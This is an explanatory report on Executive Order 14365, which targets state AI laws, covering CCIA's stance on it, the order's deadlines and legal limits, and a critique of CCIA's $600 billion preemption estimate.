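# CCIA's support for Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws

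## What the executive order does and what CCIA said about it

Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", tells federal agencies to challenge state laws on artificial intelligence (AI) and to prepare one national framework to replace them. President Donald Trump signed it on 11 December 2025, after Congress had twice declined to block state AI laws. Colorado's law, the only one the order singles out, prohibits "algorithmic discrimination". Other state laws deal with chatbots, AI-made images or what developers must disclose. Technology companies call these differing laws a "patchwork", whether or not they conflict. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group in Washington, is among the organisations linked with support for the order, though the wording of its statement is unconfirmed.

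### CCIA and its members

CCIA is a trade association, a group that companies in one industry join and fund to lobby legislators, comment on proposed rules and publish research on their behalf. It takes positions its members can accept, though any single member may want more or less. Its members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, which build AI systems and sell them in every state. Matt Schruers is its president and chief executive, and other officers speak for it in their own fields.

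CCIA says it has worked on technology policy for more than 50 years. It has a European arm and a Research Center, and it uses figures from the center's studies in its lobbying.

### Preemption, and why an order cannot achieve it

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. It normally requires an act of Congress or an agency rule that Congress has authorised. Congress can say in a statute that it overrides state law. If it doesn't, a court may still find that a state law conflicts with a federal one and must give way, which lawyers call implied preemption.

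How much room states keep depends on the form of preemption. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum and leaves stricter state laws in force. The federal minimum wage works this way, and many states require more. Under ceiling preemption, states may not exceed the federal standard. Federal law on nutrition labels is close to this, since a state generally cannot require a different label. A federal floor for AI would let Colorado or California have stricter laws, while a ceiling would not.

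The December 2025 order never uses either term, but its wording suggests a ceiling. Under the official text, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the future framework "must forbid" state laws that conflict with the order's policy. That policy is to sustain American AI dominance through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. A state law that requires much more than the federal minimum seems unlikely to be consistent with that.

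The order did not displace any state law when it was signed. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the officials who work for him. *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025), by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, explains that the president cannot override state laws automatically, so the order uses the powers he does have. *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), by the law firm ZwillGen, notes that state AI laws stay enforceable unless a court or Congress acts. The signing therefore did not change the duties that companies represented by CCIA had under state law.

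The order's text is consistent with this reading. It says the administration "must act with the Congress" to get a national standard, and presents everything else as a stopgap until one exists. Under its closing provisions, the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the federal government, so a company cannot use it to sue an agency that misses a deadline.

### The instructions and their deadlines

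Trump says he is acting because fifty regulatory regimes make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups", because some state laws push developers to build ideological bias into their models, and because some reach beyond the state's borders and so interfere with interstate commerce. He then directs different officials to act on different timetables.

| Section of the order | Who must act | Task | Deadline |
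|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Create the AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January 2026 |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish an evaluation that names "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 |
| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce | Set conditions on leftover broadband money | 11 March 2026 |
| 5(b) | All agencies | Assess whether other grants can carry similar conditions | None |
| 6 | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce names the laws |
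| 7 | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Issue a policy statement on "truthful outputs" | 11 March 2026 |
| 8 | Two White House advisers | Draft a legislative recommendation | None |

Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that agencies had not completed or publicly announced any of the three tasks due on 11 March. A White House official promised more progress in the weeks and months ahead.

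### The AI Litigation Task Force

The Task Force is a Justice Department group whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with the order's policy. A court can't strike down a state law just because it is inconsistent with a president's policy, so the order lists legal grounds for these challenges.

One ground is that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. This argument needs no federal AI statute, because courts read the Constitution's grant of power over interstate commerce as a limit on what states may do. Another is that existing federal regulations preempt the state law, which requires the Justice Department to find a regulation that does so. The last is a catch-all for laws that are "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment". The Attorney General can use that judgment to decide what the department files, but it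 does not bind the judge.

The department met this deadline. JD Supra's *March 2026* (2026), a legal briefing on the order's timetable, cites a CBS News report of 9 January that the department had created the Task Force. Evidence of lawsuits is harder to find. Axios reported in April that technology companies and state legislators were still waiting to learn which laws the Task Force would challenge.

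The Justice Department entered a dispute over a state AI law in August. Minnesota's HF 1606 bars anyone who controls a website, app or software from letting users "nudify" or sexually alter images with AI, with penalties of up to $500,000. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state in July on First Amendment grounds and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case proceeds. On 18 August the department filed a statement of interest, a brief that gives the government's view in a case between other parties. According to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026), the department took no side on the injunction. It argued that Minnesota's law reaches further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

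That second argument is close to the order's own reasoning, but the filing is a much smaller step than a federal lawsuit against Minnesota. It is unconfirmed whether the Task Force had filed its own lawsuit against any state by December 2026.

In November 2026 the department set up another AI task force with a similar name. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes it as coordinating the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, which is a different job from challenging state laws.

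### The Commerce Department's list and the broadband money

Much of the order depends on the evaluation of state laws that section 4 requires from the Commerce Department. Commerce must identify "onerous" laws that conflict with the order's policy, and laws it thinks the Task Force should look at. The order does not define "onerous", but the list must at least include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel developers or deployers to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. Commerce may also name state laws that it thinks promote innovation.

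That leaves the Commerce Department a lot of discretion. ZwillGen expected the list to include requirements for bias testing, impact assessments and transparency. According to Baker Botts' *March 2026* (2026), whether the department chose a handful of broad AI statutes or the scores of narrower laws that states enacted in 2025 would indicate how far the administration meant to go. Commerce had not published the list by 24 April, and whether it had done so by December 2026 is unconfirmed.

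Section 5 orders Commerce to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for non-deployment funds from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Congress created BEAD in 2021 to pay for states to extend high-speed internet. The non-deployment funds are the money that states did not need for building networks after the administration changed the programme's rules to lower its costs. Baker Botts put them at about $21 billion. Ineligibility depends on which laws Commerce identifies under section 4, so until there is a list, the order gives no way to tell which states would be ineligible.

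The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of Commerce that runs BEAD, postponed its guidance on 6 March, five days before the deadline. Its administrator, Arielle Roth, said the agency needed more time to review a large number of comments and wanted to hear again from state broadband officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). About $20 billion was still on hold on 30 June, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026), and Roth told a House subcommittee to expect guidance "this summer".

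On 3 September the NTIA issued a policy notice directing some of the money to homes and businesses that still lacked service. State officials welcomed the extra coverage but had mixed feelings about the notice, and further guidance was not imminent, according to Neenan (2026), in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*. It is unconfirmed whether the notice contains the condition about AI laws, or whether any state has lost money because of such a condition. The whole sum was long delayed, which the NTIA attributed in March to its review of comments. This delay is not a penalty on particular states, although a governor considering an AI bill might reasonably have worried about both.

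Section 5 also covers grants other than broadband funding. Every agency must review its discretionary grants, where officials have some choice over who receives the money, and decide whether it can make them conditional on states not enacting conflicting AI laws. A state that already has such a law could instead sign a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period. This could matter more than the BEAD provision, since it covers more programmes and lets an agency stop a state from enforcing a law without winning a court case. But the order requires only an assessment, sets no deadline and does not require agencies to publish their decisions.

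The FCC's task also depends on the Commerce list. Within 90 days after Commerce publishes its identification of state laws, the FCC chairman must open a proceeding on whether to set a federal standard for what developers report and disclose about their AI models, which would preempt conflicting state laws. A late list would therefore delay the proceeding. The standard would impose a new federal duty on developers as well as protect them from conflicting state ones, and it could preempt state law only if Congress has given the FCC the authority to set it. Whether the proceeding had opened by December 2026 is unconfirmed.

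### The FTC and "truthful outputs"

The FTC's assignment has produced the most developed legal argument so far. The order told the agency's chairman to explain when Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices, preempts state laws that require changes to an AI model's truthful outputs. The FTC issued a proposal on 1 July 2026, nearly four months late, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). Commissioners voted 2 to 0 to publish it and took public comments until 31 July.

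PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* explains the FTC's reasoning. If a state bans algorithmic discrimination and makes developers liable for statistically uneven results across protected groups, a developer may alter otherwise accurate outputs to avoid liability. A developer that does this without telling customers, while still marketing the system as accurate, deceives them, which the FTC Act forbids whatever the motive. Because a state cannot compel a company to break a federal statute, the FTC argues that the state's requirement must yield where the two conflict. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) applied this argument to Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which it said "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models".

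The FTC's argument is weakest in its use of the word "quietly". A developer that tells customers it adjusts its outputs may not be deceiving anyone, in which case it can obey both laws and the conflict shrinks or disappears. The example is also factually disputed. Government Technology's *Trump Signs Executive Order Reining in State AI Regulation* pointed out that Colorado's law contained no provision requiring changes to model outputs. The FTC claims that the law creates pressure to make such changes, which is harder to prove than an explicit requirement.

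Colorado had also changed its law, the order's main example, before the FTC proposed to act on it. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) called the act "since-revised", while the summary of Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) called the regulations "already repealed". Both descriptions could be right if legislators replaced the old text with a new act. According to PPC Land, the revised law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

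The proposal gives CCIA's members an argument against state discrimination laws, but it also describes how the FTC would pursue AI companies that steer their systems towards undisclosed aims, including ideological ones. A company could face a federal deception claim over how it complied with a state law, or state enforcement if it refused to comply. A policy statement would not settle that conflict, because it announces how an agency interprets a statute, and courts reach their own interpretations. Whether the FTC had adopted a final version by December 2026 is unconfirmed.

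### The recommendation to Congress

Section 8 is the part of the order that leads most directly to preemption, because it calls for legislation. It required the president's Special Advisor for AI and Crypto and his science and technology assistant to draft a recommendation for a uniform federal framework that preempts conflicting state laws. The White House released the recommendation in March 2026. Axios described it as a four-page list of priorities that gave Congress a starting point but little of the detail a statute would need.

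The order told the drafters to leave some areas to the states. They could not propose to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on:

- child safety
- AI computing and data centre infrastructure, except for generally applicable permitting reforms
- a state government's own purchase and use of AI
- "other topics as shall be determined"

The exceptions in section 8 limit only what the White House may recommend to Congress. The sections on the Task Force, the Commerce list and the broadband money do not repeat them. ZwillGen told clients that the order carves child safety out of "federal preemption efforts", which is broader than the text supports. The order excludes state child-safety laws that touch AI from the recommendation but does not expressly protect them from the Attorney General. The White House could also use the last, open-ended exception to spare more state laws, but the order gives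 no criteria for when it should.

### CCIA's statement on the order

The date, speaker, and wording of CCIA's statement on the December 2025 order are unconfirmed, so it is unclear which provisions the association praised, what it asked Congress to do, or what it did not address. A company can want one national AI law and still dislike withholding rural broadband money to get it, and no confirmed statement shows whether CCIA supports or opposes that method.

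On 12 December, the day after the signing, CCIA (2025) published a release about a different executive order, issued in July 2025, on exports of American AI technology. It announced comments to the Commerce Department on a programme to promote those exports. CCIA asked for flexibility, warned against "rigid consortium structures" and wanted the government to reduce digital trade barriers abroad. The release quotes Jonathan McHale, CCIA's vice president for digital trade, and does not mention state AI laws.

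CCIA (2026) responded to the White House recommendation on 20 March, describing the framework as including proposals "aimed at maintaining the U.S. position as a global leader in AI". It cited its Research Center's finding that three in five American adults were using generative AI less than three years after the first public release of such a tool, which it called the fastest adoption of any general-purpose technology in modern history. Rapid adoption is a good reason to care about AI policy, but it is weaker evidence that state laws hold the technology back, since states were passing AI laws during the same period.

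CCIA also follows state AI laws closely. It announced its 2026 Artificial Intelligence Landscape Report under a headline about expanding state regulation, and said the report showed "bipartisan interest in regulating the emerging technology" (CCIA, 2026). CCIA acknowledges here that demand for state rules comes from both parties, even though it wants federal preemption.

In June 2026, CCIA published "CCIA Supports Administration's AI Executive Order" about an order on frontier models (the most capable AI systems) and security that Trump had signed that day. Its headline makes it the document most likely to be mistaken for a statement on the December order. CCIA (2026) singled out for praise a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models and protections for companies' confidential information and intellectual property. It is not a statement on the December order, which targets state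 laws.

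## The patchwork argument and the $600 billion estimate

CCIA's case for preemption is largely economic. It argues that differing state laws slow the adoption of AI, and that slower adoption makes the country poorer. In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035. He made the estimate about two weeks before Trump signed the December 2025 order, when Congress was considering whether to add preemption to the annual defence bill.

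The patchwork argument is that differing state AI laws raise companies' compliance costs and legal risk. Businesses would then adopt AI more slowly, workers would gain less productivity, GDP would grow less and the Treasury would collect less tax.

Wagener describes three ways differing laws slow adoption. Roll-outs take longer because vendors spend time on state-specific features and contract terms instead of new products. Markets shrink because each state with its own rules becomes a separate small market, which gives developers less reason to invest and employers less reason to train staff. Legal risk also rises. If one state lets individuals sue over an AI tool, companies may stop offering that kind of tool there, or anywhere if insurers refuse to cover the risk.

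He wants Congress to preempt "discriminatory" state laws, by which he means laws that single out AI. This would leave in place a fraud statute that applies regardless of the tool used, but would presumably preempt Colorado's AI act, which addresses discrimination.

All three mechanisms are plausible. How much they matter depends on how many state laws bind companies, whether those laws conflict, and what it costs to obey them.

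### What the 131 laws are

Wagener counts 1,134 bills "to regulate AI" that state legislators introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Forty states enacted at least one, and the average was 2.6 per state. He warns that AI deployment could "slow to a crawl" if states continue at that pace and each law conflicts with another state's.

He took the numbers from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which tracks bills for the legislatures. NCSL's list covers legislation about AI, a much wider category than regulation of AI companies. NCSL's *AI Legislation Trends Across the States* (2025) sorted the year's bills by topic, apparently counting some under more than one. Private-sector use came first with 475 bills, followed by government with 251, criminal use with 195, studies with 142 and appropriations with 100. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) reviewed the NCSL-tracked bills for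 the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, and found in *The State of State AI* that only 30.1% set obligations for industry. The largest theme in NCSL's data was how governments buy, use and oversee AI, according to the University of Florida Public Utility Center's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026).

Those breakdowns cover bills that legislators introduced. How many of the exact 131 enacted laws bind private companies is unconfirmed, but a separate count comes very close to CCIA's and does sort the enacted laws. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), by a firm that tracks state legislation for clients, found 136 laws out of 1,136 bills. Of these, 110 put no mandate on private developers or on businesses that use AI:

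| What the law does | Laws enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Restricts deepfakes (a few of these also bind websites) | 65 |
| Sets rules only for the public sector | 19 |
| Contains no mandate, such as a law that sets up a study group | 26 |
| Puts a mandate on private developers or users of AI | 26 |

Most of the 26 laws with private mandates are narrow too. MultiState classified only five as broad, and fifteen apply to businesses using AI in a particular field, such as health insurance, food delivery or public utilities.

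Some of the year's other measures could hardly slow an AI company down. North Dakota made it a crime to stalk someone with an AI-powered robot, and New Jersey adopted a resolution urging AI companies to make voluntary commitments on whistleblowers, according to the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader*.

CCIA's count also leaves out laws that matter a great deal to large developers. Wagener used a version of the NCSL list last updated on 10 July 2025. That was before California's governor signed SB 53, which requires large developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks, and before New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act. His table lists three laws for California, five for New York and ten for North Dakota.

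Other trackers defined an AI law differently and got very different totals. The Transparency Coalition, which favours regulation, counted just over 70 new laws, CFO Dive reported. Gluck and colleagues followed 210 bills aimed at industry and found that 20 had passed both chambers by the autumn, 11 of which governors had signed. So the number of 2025 laws that a company's lawyers had to worry about was probably in the twenties.

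However, a low count doesn't prove that the burden is small. One broad law like Colorado's could cost a company more than all 65 deepfake laws together. The number of relevant bills has also grown since. Legislators introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots alone in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) describes an "increasingly fragmented compliance landscape", which independently supports part of CCIA's argument.

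### Laws that differ and laws that conflict

State laws can ask for different things without conflicting, as long as a company can obey both. Wagener writes that state requirements "are beginning to diverge", which is true, but he then describes developers who must choose one state's rules and leave the other state. He does not name a pair of state laws that forces this choice.

The rules on safety incidents show how laws can differ without conflicting. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require developers of the most capable models to report serious safety incidents to the state. California allows 15 days and New York allows 72 hours, so a developer that reports an incident to both states within 72 hours of discovering it meets both deadlines.

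That developer still has more work than it would under a single law, because it has to file twice and its lawyers have to check whether the event counts as an incident under each state's definition. New York has also in effect set the deadline for everyone. A company could reasonably object to that, but its objection would be to New York's strictness, and a single federal deadline of 72 hours would not resolve it.

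Chatbot laws are similar. According to MultiState's summaries, California requires companion chatbots to have a protocol on suicide and self-harm, to tell users they are talking to a machine if they might think otherwise, and to remind minors every three hours to take a break. New York requires a self-harm protocol and a notice, and Maine requires a disclosure where a chatbot might mislead a consumer. A company that follows California's rules everywhere probably meets most of the other two states' requirements. But California exempts customer-service bots and bots in video games, and a company cannot assume that other states do, so it has to check each product against each state's definition.

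Schruers raised the problem of definitions at a panel in Washington on 1 December 2026. He also gave an example closer to a real conflict: some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict collecting or retaining the personal information that could be used to do so, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. If one state requires age checks and another prohibits collecting the information needed for them, a company can't satisfy both by following the stricter rule, because neither rule is simply a stricter version of the other.

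Keith does not name the statutes, and whether they truly conflict depends on their wording. If one state bans only keeping the data, a company can comply with both laws by checking a user's age and then deleting the record. That may not be possible if the state bans collecting the data at all. Even then, a company could sometimes follow each state's rule for that state's residents, though it would have to run two systems.

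The example also fits awkwardly with the December 2025 order. Age-verification laws mostly exist to protect children, and the order directed the White House not to propose preempting state child-safety laws. Some AI laws do require age checks, including Texas HB 581, which applies to websites that offer tools for making sexual images. But a federal AI law that followed the order's exceptions might not resolve CCIA's best example of a conflict.

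In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) looked at how Congress had handled earlier technologies, from cars to genetically modified food. They found that differing state laws alone were rarely enough to justify preemption. The industry also had to form a truly national market, in which the savings from uniform rules outweighed the benefits of local choice. They thought the development of large AI models met that test but many uses of AI, such as screening mortgage applications, did not.

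In September 2025 they judged that the feared chaos of conflicting state laws "has not materialized", but added that it still could. The chatbot bills of 2026 are a reason to take that warning seriously. CCIA can also use their history of car emissions rules, in which manufacturers adapted to two standards, California's and everyone else's, but not to more.

### Compliance costs and adoption

Schruers argued at the same panel that inconsistent rules cost small businesses the most, and that some services might withdraw from states where compliance is too hard. The logic is sound because a legal review of fifty states' laws costs roughly the same whether a company has ten customers or ten million, so a small company pays more per customer.

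The evidence for the patchwork argument is much weaker than its logic. Wagener's estimate contains no figure for what a company of any size spends on complying with state AI laws, and good independent figures for small firms seem to be lacking. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are aimed at developers of the most capable models, few of whom are small businesses. Small firms are more likely to come under the narrow laws, where the duty itself may be cheap, such as telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot, but finding out which states require it costs more.

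Adoption figures are easier to find and show no obvious slowdown. In the second half of 2024, 26.4% of American workers used generative AI at work, according to survey data cited in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), a study for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Arnon thought this was somewhat faster than the spread of personal computers, the internet, smartphones or cloud computing at the same stage. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a count of 107 AI laws passed by states in 2024. CCIA's own figure from March 2026, three in five American adults, also points to rapid adoption. Six months after the order, states were "increasingly" regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

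State laws could still be doing harm. Adoption can rise quickly and still rise more slowly than it would have under one national rule, and nobody can observe what would have happened under that rule. Some of the laws that companies fear most had also not yet taken effect, including Colorado's revised act, which does so only in January 2027. And a count of adults who have tried a chatbot is weak evidence about hospitals or banks, where legal risk probably matters more.

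Comparing states with strict and light laws would be a better test, but it would miss any effect a law has in other states. Companies often sell the same product everywhere, so a strict law in California could slow adoption in Ohio too.

### How CCIA gets to $600 billion

The estimate has two parts, $39 billion in cheaper federal contracts and $561 billion in extra tax revenue.

For the contracts, Wagener starts with the roughly $1.3 trillion the government would spend over ten years on professional services, such as consultants and accountants. A CCIA survey found that workers who use AI are 15% more productive on average. He assumes that preemption would raise AI adoption among these contractors by 20%. Multiplying the two percentages gives a 3% productivity gain, and 3% of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion.

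He gives no source for the 20%. The multiplication works only if he means 20 percentage points, so that one worker in five starts using AI because of preemption. If half of the workers already use it and adoption rises by 20%, then one worker in ten is a new user, the gain is 1.5% and the saving is about $20 billion. He also assumes that competition would force contractors to pass the savings on to the government.

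The revenue estimate makes up more than nine-tenths of the total and has a much bigger problem. Wagener adds a gain to the Congressional Budget Office's GDP forecast that grows in a nearly straight line to 1.5% in 2035. This raises GDP by $47 billion in 2026 and $659 billion in 2035, or about $3.24 trillion over the decade. Federal receipts average 17.3% of GDP, so the added revenue comes to $561 billion.

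The 1.5% comes from Arnon's study, where it is the whole effect of generative AI on GDP by 2035, compared with having no AI. Wagener's table lists it as the effect of preemption. That would be right only if AI added nothing to the American economy for ten years unless Congress preempted state laws. Wagener writes only that without preemption adoption would "likely slow significantly", which would push "most" of the benefits beyond the ten years. By his own account, then, the figure should be lower than $561 billion.

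Arnon projected adoption from the history of computers, the internet, cloud computing and smartphones. He did not assume preemption, and his study mentions neither preemption nor state law. A defender of CCIA could reply that those technologies spread without dozens of state laws aimed at them, so Arnon implicitly assumed light regulation. That seems fair, but preemption could then recover only the part of the gain that state laws would otherwise prevent.

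Nobody knows how large that part is. If it is a tenth, the extra revenue is about $56 billion. Another guess comes from applying Wagener's assumption about contractors to the whole economy. If preemption raises adoption by 20% and the gains are proportional to adoption, then about a sixth of the total, or $94 billion, depends on preemption. Wagener suggested that $600 billion could pay for a $2,500 "AI dividend check" for every adult citizen. With a tenth of the revenue and all of the contract savings, the check would be about $400.

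Other forecasts also suggest that $561 billion is too high. In what he calls a very preliminary analysis, Arnon estimated that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion from 2026 to 2035. *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, gives a similar figure, roughly $435 billion. CCIA's estimate for preemption alone is larger than either estimate for all of AI. Timing may explain part of the gap, since Arnon expects the gains to start slowly and peak in the early 2030s, while Wagener's nearly straight-line path puts more of them in earlier years.

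CCIA's best defence is that Penn Wharton's forecast is the lowest of the four that Wagener lists. Goldman Sachs projected a gain of $4.5 trillion a year by 2035, almost seven times as much. If Goldman is right, preemption would need to account for only about 15% of AI's benefits to bring in the same revenue. Arnon also warns that new data could change his projections significantly. The $600 billion estimate is therefore possible, but supporting it would take evidence that state laws hold back about 15% of the gains, and Wagener offers none.

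He also leaves out the costs of preemption. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that Congress has usually replaced the state laws it preempts with a federal rule. Companies would have to spend money complying with that rule too. If the state laws prevent some fraud or injury, preempting them would also allow more of that harm.

CFO Dive and S&P Global (2025) reported the $600 billion figure within days, without mentioning that the revenue part counts all of AI's projected gain. A year later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) pointed out that CCIA itself had supplied the assumptions behind the figure, and that the figure did not come from an independent estimate.

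### Why the estimate more than doubled in six months

Wagener had published a smaller estimate on 27 May 2025, while Congress was considering an earlier proposal to block state AI laws. CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) put the benefit at "up to $269 billion" over ten years.

| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from using AI | 25% | 15% |
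| Extra adoption due to preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Savings on federal contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Source for AI's effect on GDP | Goldman Sachs | Penn Wharton |
| Added GDP over ten years | $1.2 trillion | $3.24 trillion |
| Federal receipts as a share of GDP | 17% | 17.3% |
| Extra tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | $269 billion | $600 billion |

The contract savings fell because Wagener replaced a 25% productivity gain, which he had taken from economics papers, with the 15% from CCIA's survey. Revenue rose mainly because he changed how he added up the growth. In May he took a Goldman Sachs projection that AI would raise annual growth by about 0.4 percentage points, converted it to $120 billion a year, and multiplied by ten. But faster growth accumulates, so an economy that grows 0.4 points faster every year is about $120 billion larger after one year, $240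 billion larger after two, and so on. If he had added up those increasing amounts over the ten years, the May figure for extra GDP would have been about $6.6 trillion instead of $1.2 trillion.

The November version lets the gains accumulate, which is the better method, and uses a much more cautious forecast of AI's effects, but its total is still more than double the earlier one. Both versions attribute all of AI's projected growth to preemption, and both use the same unsourced assumption of 20% for extra adoption.

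## Who else backed the order, and who opposed it

Some trade groups that supported the December 2025 order praised Trump for taking on state AI laws. Others mainly welcomed his request for a bill, and one of them warned that a court fight over the order would be no better than the patchwork of state laws. Most critics objected to the order's method, and several of them also want a national AI law.

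### Trade groups that praised the order

NetChoice, an internet trade group, claimed in *President Trump Defends America From AI Red Tape Patchwork* that the order "would preempt overly burdensome state rules", but no executive order can do that by itself. Its policy director, Patrick Hedger, welcomed the order's attention to the First Amendment and offered to help the administration. NetChoice has taken free-speech cases to the Supreme Court, so it could be a useful ally against state disclosure rules.

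INCOMPAS (2025), which represents communications and AI infrastructure companies, was at least as enthusiastic. Its chief executive, Chip Pickering, called the signing "a defining moment in America's AI future".

TechNet, a network of technology executives, called the order "an important step" but said that Congress had to act too. Its president, Linda Moore, said that states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, "creating a maze of conflicting and unworkable requirements". Most of those bills never became law, so they imposed no requirements.

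Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) commended Trump for addressing the patchwork of state AI laws and said it was essential for Congress to make a national policy permanent. Nine days before the signing, S&P Global reported that the Chamber supported a moratorium on state and local AI rules.

### Trade groups that mainly wanted a bill

The Business Software Alliance, or BSA (2025), was more selective, welcoming the order's "call to advance federal legislation". Its lobbyist Craig Albright said the best way to remove barriers to AI was a law "grounded in areas of consensus", and did not mention the AI Litigation Task Force. The Information Technology Industry Council also welcomed the order, and its chief executive offered to help prepare the legislative recommendation, according to Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting 'cumbersome' state AI regulation* (2025). The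 Software & Information Industry Association reportedly said that lasting preemption would have to come through means other than the order, but the wording of its statement is unconfirmed.

ACT (The App Association), which represents small technology companies, was the least satisfied. Its president, Morgan Reed, said small firms in Europe were waiting six to nine months for the latest AI tools because of the EU's AI law, and he feared state laws would cause similar delays for American ones. But he added that "a lengthy court fight over the constitutionality of an Executive Order isn't any better". During a lawsuit, a company has to keep obeying the state law without knowing whether it will survive. Alston & Bird's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Aiming to Curb State AI Regulation* (2025) advised clients to keep complying.

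None of the statements from NetChoice, TechNet, the Chamber, BSA and ACT defended withholding broadband money from states.

CCIA's statements are closest to those of BSA and the Chamber. Two weeks before the signing, CCIA argued that Congress should preempt state laws through the defence bill. A year later, Schruers said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that what mattered was whether the country had a harmonised national approach, Keith reported. Only Congress can fully provide that. The Task Force might get courts to strike down state laws one at a time, but it can't write a common rule to replace them. What CCIA said about the order itself is unconfirmed, so there is no good basis for grouping it with NetChoice.

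### Think tanks that backed the order

Daniel Castro directs the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology. He defended the order in *The White House AI Order Sends the Right Message* as a way to pressure Congress to act. He conceded that executive action alone could not solve the problem, but called the pressure "intentional—and overdue".

The free-market R Street Institute hoped for more immediate results. In *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets*, it suggested that the Task Force start with the complaints about state laws that companies and others had sent the Justice Department earlier in 2025. It also warned federal agencies not to use the order to expand their powers without clear authorisation from Congress.

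Other groups that want preemption had less confidence in the order. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that a later president could quickly revoke it and that it would change little unless courts ruled for the government. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which litigates for free enterprise, approved when the administration turned its attention to Congress, "where it should be".

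### The legal objection

Alan Butler runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group that, since the order, has opposed each federal attempt to preempt state AI laws. Butler (2025) wrote in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, and he saw the order as an admission that Congress would not pass a moratorium.

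The main precedent on presidential power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Congress had rejected giving presidents that kind of power five years earlier. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress. Critics can draw a parallel with the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against a moratorium in July 2025 and the failed attempt to add preemption to the defence bill that December.

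The best reply is that Trump told the Justice Department to sue, which presidents can do without a new statute, and did not declare any state law void. *Youngstown* is a bigger threat to the broadband condition, because there the administration would be adding a term to money Congress had already granted. Butler thinks federal law does not allow that condition, because Senator Ted Cruz's moratorium proposal would have created a similar one by statute. The order applies the condition only as far as federal law allows, which makes the condition easier to defend in court but may leave it with little effect.

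The interstate commerce argument for the lawsuits looks weak. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, although nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states. The Court declined to strike down a state law just because it changes how businesses elsewhere operate. Trump's complaint that state AI laws reach beyond state borders is similar to the argument the Court rejected in that case.

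The government could also rely on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a state law that treats local and outside companies alike can still fail if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, argued in its submission *DOJ RFI on State Laws Having Significant Adverse Effects* (2025) that inconsistent interpretations of state consumer protection law would unduly burden AI services. But a court would want evidence of the burden, and CCIA's $600 billion estimate would be little help because it contains no figure for compliance costs.

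Winning in court might also have effects the administration doesn't want. In Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025), Mike Masnick argued that a broad ruling on interstate commerce could invalidate many other state internet laws, including Republican states' age-verification and social media laws. He mostly agrees that a single federal solution would be better, but thinks Congress has to enact it.

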